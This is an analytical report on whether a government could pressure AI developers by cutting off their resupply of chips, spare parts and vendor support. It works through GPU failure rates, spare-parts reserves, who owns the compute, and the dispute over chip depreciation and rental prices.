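# Chip resupply as state leverage over AI developers

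## What chip resupply is and why it could give a state leverage

Chip resupply is the continuing inflow of new processors, spare parts and technical support to a company that develops artificial intelligence, or to the company that rents it computers. Large developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic constantly take in new chips because some old ones fail, newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity, and customers ask for more than the developers can serve. Most of these chips cross a border on the way to the data centre, so governments can restrict them through import and export controls. An import control stops, delays or taxes goods entering a country; an export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users. A government might use such controls to stop resupply to a developer on its own soil without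 entering the data centre. "Cut-off" here means any government act that stops or sharply reduces resupply while leaving installed chips in place. A cut-off might not weaken a developer within months, because the chips it already has would keep working.

### Accelerators and what they need around them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. "Compute" means the processing capacity a developer can use, whether it owns or rents the chips.

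*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) explains that developers need compute at every stage of their work. They use it for a model's long initial training, for further training that improves particular skills, for experiments that guide the design of the next model, and for answering users. Models that reason at length before they answer use more compute per question. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its ability to build and sell models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

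An accelerator needs other hardware and continuing support to be useful. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in the same package and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Switches, cables and optical links join thousands of accelerators into a cluster that can work on one model. The cluster also needs transformers and power supplies, as well as pumps and chillers to remove heat. A shortage of one minor part can hold up the rest. In December 2026 the chip designer Broadcom named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its supply, and EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* adds that such shortages can limit the output of finished chips even when there is enough silicon. Vendor support includes the firmware, drivers, diagnostics, warranty replacements and field engineers that a maker supplies after the sale.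 A state that wanted to interrupt resupply could target these parts and services as well as the accelerators.

### Stock, inflow and three kinds of harm

A developer's installed stock is the set of chips already running in data centres that it can use. Its attrition rate is the share of those chips permanently lost to failure in a year, after repairs. The bookkeeping takes one line:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − attrition rate) + new chips

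A developer with 100,000 accelerators and an illustrative attrition rate of 5 per cent a year would end the year with 155,000 if 60,000 new chips arrived, and with 95,000 if none did. After a second year without new chips, it would have 90,250. A complete cut-off reduces new deliveries to zero and, at least at first, changes nothing else. But the attrition rate may later rise, because repairs depend on spare parts and vendor support, which a thorough cut-off would also stop. A rate measured in normal times is therefore probably too low for a firm under embargo.

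The most direct harm from losing resupply is that a developer cannot replace chips that fail. This loss depends entirely on the attrition rate, so if few chips fail in a year, breakage alone will take years to do serious damage.

A developer can also fall behind without losing any chips. If two firms have equal stocks and one doubles its stock while the other gets nothing, the other's share of their combined compute falls from a half to a third. Newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, so older chips lose value even while they still work. This obsolescence makes the gap wider than a count of chips would suggest. Analysts therefore often convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same processing capacity.

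How much the gap matters depends on how closely a model's abilities follow the compute used to train it. According to Egan, as of mid-2025 the compute used to train notable models was doubling about every five and a half months, while better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that pace, a firm with a fixed stock of chips could, after a year, train a model that would earlier have taken nearly three times as much compute. But the firm's rivals also improve their algorithms, and they run them on more chips.

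If resupply stopped, unmet demand would be the harm that showed up soonest in a developer's accounts. Anthropic's prospectus described conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A firm in that position turns work away even while its supply of chips grows, and would turn away more if the supply stopped growing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so they need not wait for more capacity.

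A developer can reduce one of these harms by accepting more of another. Anthropic's compute bill for the same six months was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third. Most of the rest went to research and development. A firm cut off from new chips could move machines from research to serving customers and keep its revenue up for a good while, but its next model would be weaker. Steady sales in the months after a cut-off would therefore be poor evidence that the cut-off had failed.

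A cut-off could also cost a developer money. Global Data Center Hub describes a company that orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and commits to buildings and power before chips. Some of the power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, and the company must pay whether or not it uses what it has reserved. If a cut-off came after the company had committed to the buildings and power but before it had committed to the chips, it would be paying for data centres without chips, unless its contracts released it.

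### Who holds the chips

Much of the installed stock that developers use belongs to other companies, such as cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out their compute. The biggest cloud providers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These four and Meta, which is not a major cloud company, are the five American "hyperscalers". The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs.

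Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google's and Meta's AI laboratories mostly run on chips their parent companies own, though Meta also rents some capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented their compute from other companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI got its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

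Who imports the chips determines where a government would need to direct its order. Blocking shipments to an AI developer would achieve little if the developer rents computing from cloud providers that import the chips. Blocking the cloud providers' shipments would hit all their other customers, including hospitals, banks and very likely parts of the government itself. The remaining option is to let the chips in and forbid the providers to rent them to that developer, but that means regulating a service, which customs controls are poorly suited to do.

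The compute that others use makes the problem worse for the state, because a developer that cannot get new chips could bid for old ones already in use elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. "New chips" in the equation therefore has to mean any chips new to the developer. If an order covers only newly made chips, the developer can still buy used ones.

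The companies that rent compute to AI developers have interests of their own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could put their own compute needs first. Anthropic also rents more than 220,000 GPUs (PitchBook, 2026) from SpaceX, which develops rival models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that one agreement between the two companies costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month and that either can cancel it on 90 days' notice. A supplier under pressure from a government could use such a clause even if the government never issued an order.

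The division between chip owners and tenants is also shifting. Anthropic has begun to lease chips itself, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, and to house them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it. OpenAI plans to buy Google's TPUs, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, but it also continues to rent. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years. The more chips a developer buys or leases in its own name, the easier it is for a state to name that developer in an order.

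### Chokepoints

The idea that a state gains power by controlling a supply route others depend on is old, but its current form comes from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They observe that large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points through which most of the traffic passes. A state with authority over a hub can watch what flows through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect.

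Besides the right geography, the state needs domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with financial messaging, the system banks use to instruct one another to make transfers. The United States and its allies could both gather information from financial messaging and shut countries out of it. On the internet, the United States could gather information from the hubs, but it had no institutions for demanding that they exclude another state.

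In a 2023 interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT, Farrell later limited the term "weaponized interdependence" to cases in which the target has no good alternative to what it loses. If Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese firms would buy it elsewhere at a higher price. A global bank shut out of dollar clearing would have no such alternative and could no longer operate as a global bank.

AI chips look more like dollar clearing than coal because a few companies dominate their supply. According to Egan's figures from July 2025, Nvidia has about 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on them. There are so few suppliers because the market is hard to enter.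 A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to reach the point where most of its chips work, and customers who switch factories have to rework their designs.

Buying from several chip designers gives a developer only limited protection. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips and has built software to move work among them. This protects it in a dispute with one vendor, but not against a government order that forbids sales to Anthropic, and the different designs are made in the same factories anyway. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's most advanced production lines, and its capacity for packaging processors together with memory, were still short in the third quarter of 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of both. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had already acknowledged in June that demand exceeded what the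 company could supply, according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). This scarcity probably helps the state, because a vendor that loses one buyer can sell the same chips to another, while the buyer will not find spare chips elsewhere.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a lasting chokepoint. It cites widespread smuggling, developers' ability to get more out of less hardware, and the growing value of spreading smaller models widely. The paper criticises American policy towards China, and some of its objections apply less well to a domestic developer. Smuggling is a much weaker objection in that case, because a government can inspect a large data centre on its own territory. The efficiency objection still applies, although the developer's competitors are also getting more efficient.

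Farrell and Newman's theory is about states that coerce others across borders, so it needs some care when applied to a state and a company on its own soil. Such a state has authority over the buyer, the landlord and the port of entry. The doubt is about its domestic institutions, namely whether its laws permit an order to cut off chip resupply and whether its courts will uphold one.

### How a cut-off differs from seizure

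A government could also seize a developer's chips or order someone to switch them off. Seizure reduces the developer's current stock at once, perhaps to nothing, while a resupply cut-off removes only new chips. A developer under a cut-off can keep serving customers and training models, and it has time to sue, negotiate, rent chips elsewhere or move abroad. The government can later lift the cut-off, and it can threaten one without shutting down a service that millions of people use. The distinction is less sharp for a developer that rents its chips. If the owner ends the lease under official pressure, the developer loses chips it already uses, just as it would if the police had seized them.

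The case for resupply as leverage therefore depends on how quickly a cut-off does harm, how complete it is, and how much it hurts the state itself. The speed depends on how often chips fail, how quickly rivals add compute, and how long a developer can get by on its research machines. The completeness depends on whether the developer can rent capacity, get it second-hand, or find other ways round the order. A cut-off would also harm other companies. According to Forlini, Broadcom, Google and Amazon could provide $42 billion, $20 billion and $15 billion respectively to finance Anthropic's expansion, so a government that cut off Anthropic's chips would also put its suppliers' money at risk.

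## How fast AI chips fail, from Meta's Llama 3 run to later studies

A chip cut-off can wear a developer down through breakage only if chips often fail permanently. The figures people usually quote come from Meta, which in 2024 published a detailed log of problems in training Llama 3 405B, then its largest language model, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Meta counted interruptions, and a chip can interrupt training many times without failing permanently, so the log doesn't show that a cluster loses 6 to 9 per cent of its chips a year, as a quick reading suggests. A later study that counted replacements found that operators had to replace fewer than 1 per cent of their chips a year.

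### Meta's log

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the training run. Work stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to the run, and the other 419 came unexpectedly. Its engineers put 148 of these down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them. A further 48 came from other parts of the GPU, such as its on-chip memory and its temperature sensors. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance of the host machines 32. The hosts' ordinary processors caused two. (The percentages printed beside these counts are too low in places: 148 is 35 per cent of 419, not 30.1, and all the GPU problems together make 64 per cent, not 58.7.)

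One faulty chip can stop 16,000 because each computes a share of every training step, and none can start the next step until all have exchanged results. Engineers therefore save the state of the model at intervals and restart from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint, after a failure. With this method Meta kept the cluster doing useful training for more than 90 per cent of the time.

To turn the GPU count into a yearly rate, divide it by the number of chips and scale 54 days up to 365:

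148 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 6.1 per cent

Adding the memory faults gives 9.1 per cent, and adding the other GPU faults gives 11.1 per cent. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* divides the run's GPU-hours by all 419 interruptions and gets one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or roughly one per chip every six years, which is equivalent to about 17 per cent a year. That rate suits Epoch AI's question of how large a training run can grow before interruptions overwhelm it, but it is a poor guide to how long a chip lasts, because the 419 interruptions include software bugs and bad cables.

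Even 6.1 per cent is probably well above the rate of permanent loss, because the count includes a chip again each time it fails, and some of the faults will have cleared after a reset. Meta did not report how many GPUs it replaced. It reported that only three interruptions needed significant manual work, but more than three chips may have broken, since software can move a job to healthy machines and leave the broken one for a technician to deal with later.

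### Faults a chip survives

A memory fault can ruin a job without putting the chip out of service. A GPU's memory stores extra check bits alongside the data, which let the hardware correct a single flipped bit. If two bits flip together, the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. An A100 or H100 then ends the program that was using the data and marks the damaged row of memory. At the next reset, it replaces that row with one of up to 512 spares, which leaves the chip usable with one fewer spare.

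*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The logs covered 895 days for the A100s and 146 for the H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors and the H100s 1,821. Most were invalid memory accesses, which either buggy software or bad hardware can cause. Only 34 of the errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s were uncorrectable memory errors. Per hour of running time, an H100 had 3.2 times as many of these as an A100. Cui and colleagues think this is mainly because the H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100 has 40.

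Remapping dealt with 59 per cent of the 24 uncorrectable errors on the H100s. In another 33 per cent, remapping failed, but the chip confined the damage to one program and stayed in service. The remaining 8 per cent left the chip unusable until someone reset it. These percentages are rough because the sample is so small. The H100s had eight remapping failures in their first months, while the A100s had none in two and a half years. Cui and colleagues point out that Nvidia gave the H100 no more spare rows than the A100, despite its much larger memory.

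Other faults are harder to classify as lasting or temporary. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on faster recovery from training failures, cites two very different figures for the share of failures that operators solved by restarting on the same hardware. The share was 22.7 per cent across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. These figures are too far apart to provide a standard discount for Meta's 148. Even when a restart did not work, the chip was not necessarily dead, since a reset, a software fix or a new cable might have been enough.

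Chips that serve users seem to need even less physical attention. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia engineers followed one of the company's own clusters, with 783 B200s and 135 other GPUs of the same Blackwell generation, for 18 weeks. They counted 5,762 restarts of the software that answers requests. The GPU was demonstrably intact in 4,443 of them, and its condition was unclear in the other 1,319. Only three episodes required a GPU reset. The paper does not count replaced chips, so it gives no attrition rate, but it suggests that a developer short of parts could keep serving users more easily than it could keep training.

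### Chips that operators replaced

Delta's operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start, and two H100s with memory errors that remapping could not fix. Scaled to a year, the rates are:

A100: 4 / 448 × 365 / 895 ≈ 0.4 per cent

H100: 2 / 608 × 365 / 146 ≈ 0.8 per cent

The logs held about 3,700 serious errors for every A100 the operators replaced. This is the best public evidence on permanent loss, but it is limited. With only two replacements in 146 days, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 per cent a year (the usual 95 per cent interval for a count that small). Delta also puts less strain on its chips than a frontier training cluster does. Its GPUs were busy only 41 to 51 per cent of the time on average, and liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C. The count also leaves out the testing period before the system opened to users, when errors were about ten times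 as frequent and the operators replaced hardware that was defective from the start.

Many kinds of equipment fail often when new, rarely in mid-life and often again as they wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the first two phases of this pattern on Delta. A developer cut off from new chips would have none to break in, so its failure rate could fall for a while. It is unclear when wear would push the rate back up, and the A100s showed no clear upward trend over 895 days. Companies' accounting lifetimes for chips don't show when that would happen, because they reflect value as well as breakage.

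Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 Blackwell B200 chips in South Korea that the company Upstage used to train a model in late 2025. Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, recorded 13 GPU hardware failures in 55 days. That is an annual rate of 17 per cent, well above the 11 per cent for all GPU faults in Meta's log. But the paper mostly describes machines returning to service after they failed. For example, one eight-GPU machine failed on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November, and another failed twice in a day.

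Lablup describes one GPU that had to be replaced. Its memory had replaced 254 rows over about 55 days, slowly at first and then rapidly, without raising an error code, until the host machine could no longer detect the chip. If this was the only GPU replaced, the replacement rate was about 1.3 per cent a year. Error logs can therefore miss a failing chip, so losses could exceed the number of logged errors.

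Failures also cluster in a few bad machines. Three of Lablup's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a training job, though the reason was sometimes slowness or caution. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, found a similar pattern in a production cluster with thousands of GPUs. They concluded that the warning signs are too noisy to reliably predict when a given GPU will fail. But when they ranked machines by failure history, the riskiest 5 per cent went on to have 64 per cent of the failures, compared with 21 per cent for the cluster's existing system. A developer under a cut-off could use such a ranking to keep its worst machines out of long training runs and to decide which to strip first for parts.

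The evidence is weakest for rack-scale systems. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs through a copper backplane so that they act almost as one machine, and a fault in the backplane can affect many chips at once. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the backplane was still unreliable after long testing and that the tools for diagnosing it were poor. They expected both to improve, and their assessment is now more than a year old. They gave no replacement rate in that passage, and good public figures for these racks are hard to find.

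### A low, middle and high attrition rate

The low rate here is 1 per cent a year, set slightly above Delta's rate to allow for harder use. It is close to the figure for Lablup's single replacement.

The middle rate, 3 per cent, is more of a judgement. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) covers about two years of operating machines with eight A100 GPUs each. About 2 per cent of the machines crashed in an average month and 5 per cent in the worst. Two per cent a month is 24 per cent a year, so if each crash permanently disabled one of the machine's eight GPUs, 3 per cent of the GPUs would be lost each year. Three per cent is also half the rate of GPU faults in Meta's log and the top of the statistical range for Delta's H100s.

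The high rate, 9 per cent, is based on counting every GPU and memory fault in Meta's log as putting a chip permanently out of use. This is very unlikely with normal repairs, but more plausible for a developer that has lost its supply of parts and has to write off chips that the maker would have fixed.

| Attrition rate per year | Chips left of 100,000 after one year | After two years | Eight-chip machines with a dead chip after one year |
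|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (low) | 99,000 | 98,010 | 7.7% |
| 3% (middle) | 97,000 | 94,090 | 21.6% |
| 9% (high) | 91,000 | 82,810 | 53.0% |

The last column gives the share of eight-chip machines with at least one failed chip. It assumes that failures strike at random, so the share is 1 − (1 − a)⁸ for an attrition rate a. This share matters because a large training job normally needs the whole machine. At the middle rate, 3,000 of 100,000 chips fail in a year, but they are spread across about 2,700 of the 12,500 machines, leaving nearly 19,000 working chips in machines with a failed one. Real failures cluster, so that number would be lower in practice. Still, a developer's losses depend at least as much on whether it can move working chips between machines as on how many chips fail.

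### From a fault to a replacement

Failures are routine in large GPU fleets. In their conference talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026), both of Nvidia, observe that a failure rate of 0.01 per cent guarantees a failure every day once a fleet passes 10,000 GPUs. Operators follow a set procedure for handling failures, and most of its steps need nothing from abroad.

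Monitoring software first reads temperatures, error codes and link speeds, and flags any machine that looks faulty. The operator then drains the machine, giving it no new work but letting any other jobs on it finish. Meanwhile, the interrupted training job restarts from its checkpoint on a spare machine. These steps all use software the operator already has.

Diagnosis takes longer. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does it. Each machine goes through many hours of stress tests. If it fails, the fault could lie in any of more than 100 replaceable parts. Google's diagnostic model uses the test results and a map of how the parts connect to identify the likely faulty part and recommend an action to the technician, often just unplugging the part and plugging it back in. The tests then run again, and the cycle repeats until the machine passes or the case goes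 to an expert. The paper reports that the model cut downtime by 18.3 per cent on GPU machines and 16.1 per cent on TPU machines, compared with hand-written rules.

A cut-off starts to matter when reseating fails and the technician needs a part. At IBM, staff could replace ordinary memory modules themselves. But the main cause of crashes was the board that holds the eight GPUs, followed by the NVLink system that connects them, and in most of these cases the vendor had to fix or replace the equipment. If the repair centre is abroad, the failed board leaves the country, and the repaired board or its replacement has to come in through customs. An order that covered accelerators but not warranty returns would leave this channel open. If the order also covered returns, the operator would lose each failed board instead of waiting for a repair or replacement.

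A developer that rents its chips sees much less of this. Modal, which rents more than 20,000 GPUs from the big cloud providers, does not try to reset individual faulty GPUs. Its software marks the whole machine as unhealthy, drains it, and then either reinstalls it or gets rid of it, and the provider supplies another (Belotti and Chang, 2025, *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer's machines mostly failed because of power faults, and that its provider promptly fixed them. An import order against only the tenant would not interrupt repairs in cases like these.

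### How long spares would last

Operators hold working machines in reserve, but they size the reserve for quick repairs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports in its *Cluster TCO Calculator* that experienced providers with more than 4,000 GPUs keep 2 to 6 per cent of their machines as spares that can take over at once. Without such spares, a job typically waits hours or days for the repair. Lablup's cluster had three spares among 63 machines, just under 5 per cent, and IBM kept about 10 per cent.

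To estimate how large the reserve should be, Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 of Delta's H100s and had to be available 99.9 per cent of the time. The job needed 5 per cent more GPUs if a failed machine took 2.2 hours to recover, and 2 per cent more if recovery took five minutes. Epoch AI's estimate for a cluster of a million GPUs was proportionally far smaller. If 20 machines failed each hour and each took a day to replace, 480 spare machines would be enough, or about 0.4 per cent of the cluster. But that reserve must be continuously replenished, and would run out in a day if no failed machine ever came back. Most do come back after a reset or a small repair, so how long a reserve lasts under a cut-off depends on the attrition rate, not the interruption rate.

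A developer that starts with 5 per cent spares and loses chips at the middle rate would use up its reserve in about 20 months if its technicians can gather the good chips into complete machines. If they cannot, every machine with a dead chip stays out of service, and the reserve lasts about two and a half months. At the high rate, the reserve lasts about six and a half months in the first case and less than one month in the second. In practice it would run out somewhat sooner in all of these cases, because part of the reserve is always covering machines that are only waiting for a reset.

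A developer that ran out of spares could keep working, though more slowly and with longer waits after each failure. It could run a slightly smaller training job. For serving, SemiAnalysis notes that where each machine answers requests on its own, the system sends traffic elsewhere when one fails.

### Working without the vendor

Stripping broken machines for parts is the obvious response to an embargo, and AI clusters suit it well because they contain thousands of identical machines. A machine with a ruined board can still supply power supplies, network cards, memory modules and cables, as well as GPUs if they are separate modules. Stripping works less well the more tightly the maker integrates the hardware. On Delta's newer machines, each H100 shares a package with its host processor, so a technician has to replace both when either fails. Stripping also can't replace a part that fails in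 every machine at about the same age, because the salvaged parts will be just as worn.

Vendors supply firmware and drivers as well as parts, and this software affects how often chips fail. On Delta's A100s, a small control processor inside the GPU caused 3,857 errors, almost all of which left the chip unusable until a reset. It caused only three on the H100s. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop partly to tighter integration and partly to better Nvidia drivers. If a developer lost access to updates, its current software would keep working, but the bugs would remain.

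Being cut off does more harm to a developer when its hardware is new. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that after Meta added AMD's MI350X to a fleet that had used only Nvidia GPUs, the rate of training failures more than halved from its peak as engineers worked through problems that appeared only at scale. A developer cut off in a new chip's first months would probably be stuck with a failure rate near the peak, while one cut off two years later would already have most of the fixes.

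The largest companies depend on vendors less than IBM did. Meta's own check for silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without crashing, caught more than twice as many cases as the vendor's tool. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a hyperscaler that controlled its network card's firmware because it had designed the card itself. When two problems drove up repairs, its engineers found and fixed both within 6 to 10 weeks. A customer using a vendor's card without the vendor's help would have had to work around such faults or replace the hardware. Google depends on vendors least, since it also writes the software for its TPUs.

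Some kinds of support would not cross a border either. Nvidia is an American company, so a developer in the United States can download a new driver from it or get a visit from one of its engineers without importing anything. Import controls would stop replacement boards from Asia, but to stop this support the government would have to order Nvidia to withhold it. Even then the damage would come slowly, because a working data centre needs vendors' engineers only for the hard cases. A chip factory depends on them more, and their withdrawal can halt it, as Fujian Jinhua found.

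Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China, mostly in Shenzhen, were repairing Nvidia H100s and A100s without Nvidia's help. US export rules barred these chips from the country, and Nvidia could not service them there. One company was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, or 6,000 a year. At the middle attrition rate, that would match the failures of 200,000 chips if every failed chip were repairable. Some won't be, because a workshop can replace a fan or mend a circuit board but cannot make a new processor. Still, these companies learned to repair smuggled chips without official parts or manuals. Repairers in the United States would have many more second-hand machines to draw on, and they could work openly unless the government also banned the repairs.

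## The depreciation dispute and how quickly a fixed stock of chips falls behind

Few chips fail permanently, so a developer that lost its resupply would be harmed mostly by having to keep old chips while its rivals bought new ones. The harm depends partly on how long an AI chip stays worth running, which investors have argued about since late 2025 in a dispute over company profits. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent for an H100 rose by more than a third, even though much better chips were on the market. Meanwhile, the world's stock of AI compute was growing about 2.6-fold a year, so an H100 could hold its price while its owner's share of total compute shrank.

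### Burry's charge

A company that buys a server reports the price as an expense spread over the years it expects to use the machine, a practice called depreciation. According to their annual reports, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave were using six years for servers when the dispute began, and Meta was using five and a half. Amazon used six years for some servers and five for others, which it had shortened from six at the start of 2025 because AI technology was changing faster.

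Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that these lifetimes are too long. According to the newsletter The Dig, his argument is that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the old ones stay economically useful for only two or three years. Burry estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation, and so overstate profits, by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who put the real economic life even shorter, at one to two years, and noted that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had all lengthened the lifetimes they assume for their servers while Nvidia went from releasing a new chip every 18 to 24 months to releasing one every year.

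*Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia and CoreWeave both defended chip lifetimes of four to six years. CoreWeave pointed out that its customers sign five-year contracts, which is decent evidence that they expect to want the chips for that long, though they may later regret signing. Duprey also gives "resale values" of 95 per cent for CoreWeave's older chips, but that figure probably describes the rent CoreWeave got when it rented the chips out again, not the price a buyer would pay. Both sides had money at stake, since Burry had bet that Nvidia's shares would fall and the two companies sell or rent out the chips.

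### One chip over three years or six

Take an H100 bought in 2023 for $30,000, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the usual price that year. If the owner spreads the price evenly, the yearly cost is:

three-year life: $30,000 / 3 = $10,000

six-year life: $30,000 / 6 = $5,000

For 100,000 chips, the difference is $500 million a year. The owner pays the same total either way, so the longer life only moves some of the cost into later years. If the chip is worthless after three years, an owner who assumed six still has $15,000 per chip on the books and must write it off at once.

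If a company buys the same number of chips every year, then after six years its yearly depreciation is the same whether it assumes a three-year or a six-year life. If the company is growing, the gap persists. For example, a company that doubles its chip spending every year reports 44 per cent less depreciation with a six-year life than with a three-year life, for as long as the doubling continues. Burry's estimate is so large because the cloud companies are expanding so fast.

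The price of newer chips gives one rough test of the two lifetimes. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times as much processing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. A buyer who could get either chip should therefore have paid no more than about $11,200 for an H100. If a chip bought for $30,000 in mid-2023 had fallen to that value in two and a half years, and kept falling by the same amount each year, it would have reached zero after about four years. This estimate leaves out electricity and the cost of the server around the chip, and it assumes that the buyer could get a GB300, which many buyers couldn't in 2026.

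### What older chips earned

Rents at first fell, as the critics expected. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* describes Amazon cutting its H100 prices by about 44 per cent in June 2025, and a few small providers asking as little as $1 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly rent on a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its rent index. It also helps arrange some of the deals, so it has a stake in the market, but other price series from 2026 moved the same way.

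Contract renewals are better evidence than list prices, because a renewing customer has looked at the alternatives and chosen to keep the old chip. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Some of the renewals run through 2028, when a chip installed in 2023 will be five years old. Such renewals would be unlikely if chips were useful for only two or three years. But they don't prove six years of useful life, and they are weak evidence about chips bought in 2026 at much higher prices.

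For a longer view, Ekrem Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, follows the prices that cloud providers post for renting a GPU by the hour without a contract. The medians are:

| GPUs, by year of release | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Older designs | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The middle group, which includes the A100 and H100, rented for a little more in 2026 than two years before, but its rent fell from 64 per cent of the newest group's to 29 per cent. Some of that drop came from a change in what providers offered, since few had Nvidia's B200 to rent in October 2024. The oldest group lost value outright, as Burry's argument implies, but several years later than the dates he gave.

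H100s cost more than the middle group's median because that group also includes cheaper cards. Akash Network (2026), using the same index, gives $3.38 an hour for an H100 in August 2026. Prices kept rising into the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its rates by about 17 per cent for the H100 and 21 per cent for the newer B300 from 1 October, according to Kavout's *Why are NVIDIA H100 GPU rental prices surging by 40%*. Digital Citizen reported firmer prices even for the A100, a 2020 design.

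The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) drew a gloomier conclusion from the spot market, where rental prices change daily. By April 2026 a B200 cost $1.80 an hour more to rent than an H200, close to the gap when the B200 first appeared, and Tunguz inferred that older chips were losing value. But the gap seems to have widened while both prices rose, so H200 owners were still earning more from their chips than before.

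Resale prices can fall much further than earnings. Nvidia's V100, the generation before the A100, once cost around $10,000 and now sells for a few hundred dollars. The newsletter Neural Foundry accepts that figure but argues that it doesn't reflect the chip's value to an operator with more work than its machines can handle. A chip that is already paid for can keep handling simple requests for years. That value is more relevant in a cut-off, because the developer would be using its chips, not selling them.

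### Why a scarce old chip keeps its value

A newer chip makes an older one less valuable only if people can get the newer one. Suppose a new chip does four times the work of an old one and rents for $4 an hour. The new chip then does the old chip's hourly work for $1, so nobody will pay more than $1 an hour for the old chip. But if every new chip is taken, the customer's choice is between the old chip and no chip. If an hour of the old chip's work is worth $3 to the customer, the old chip can rent for up to $3 an hour.

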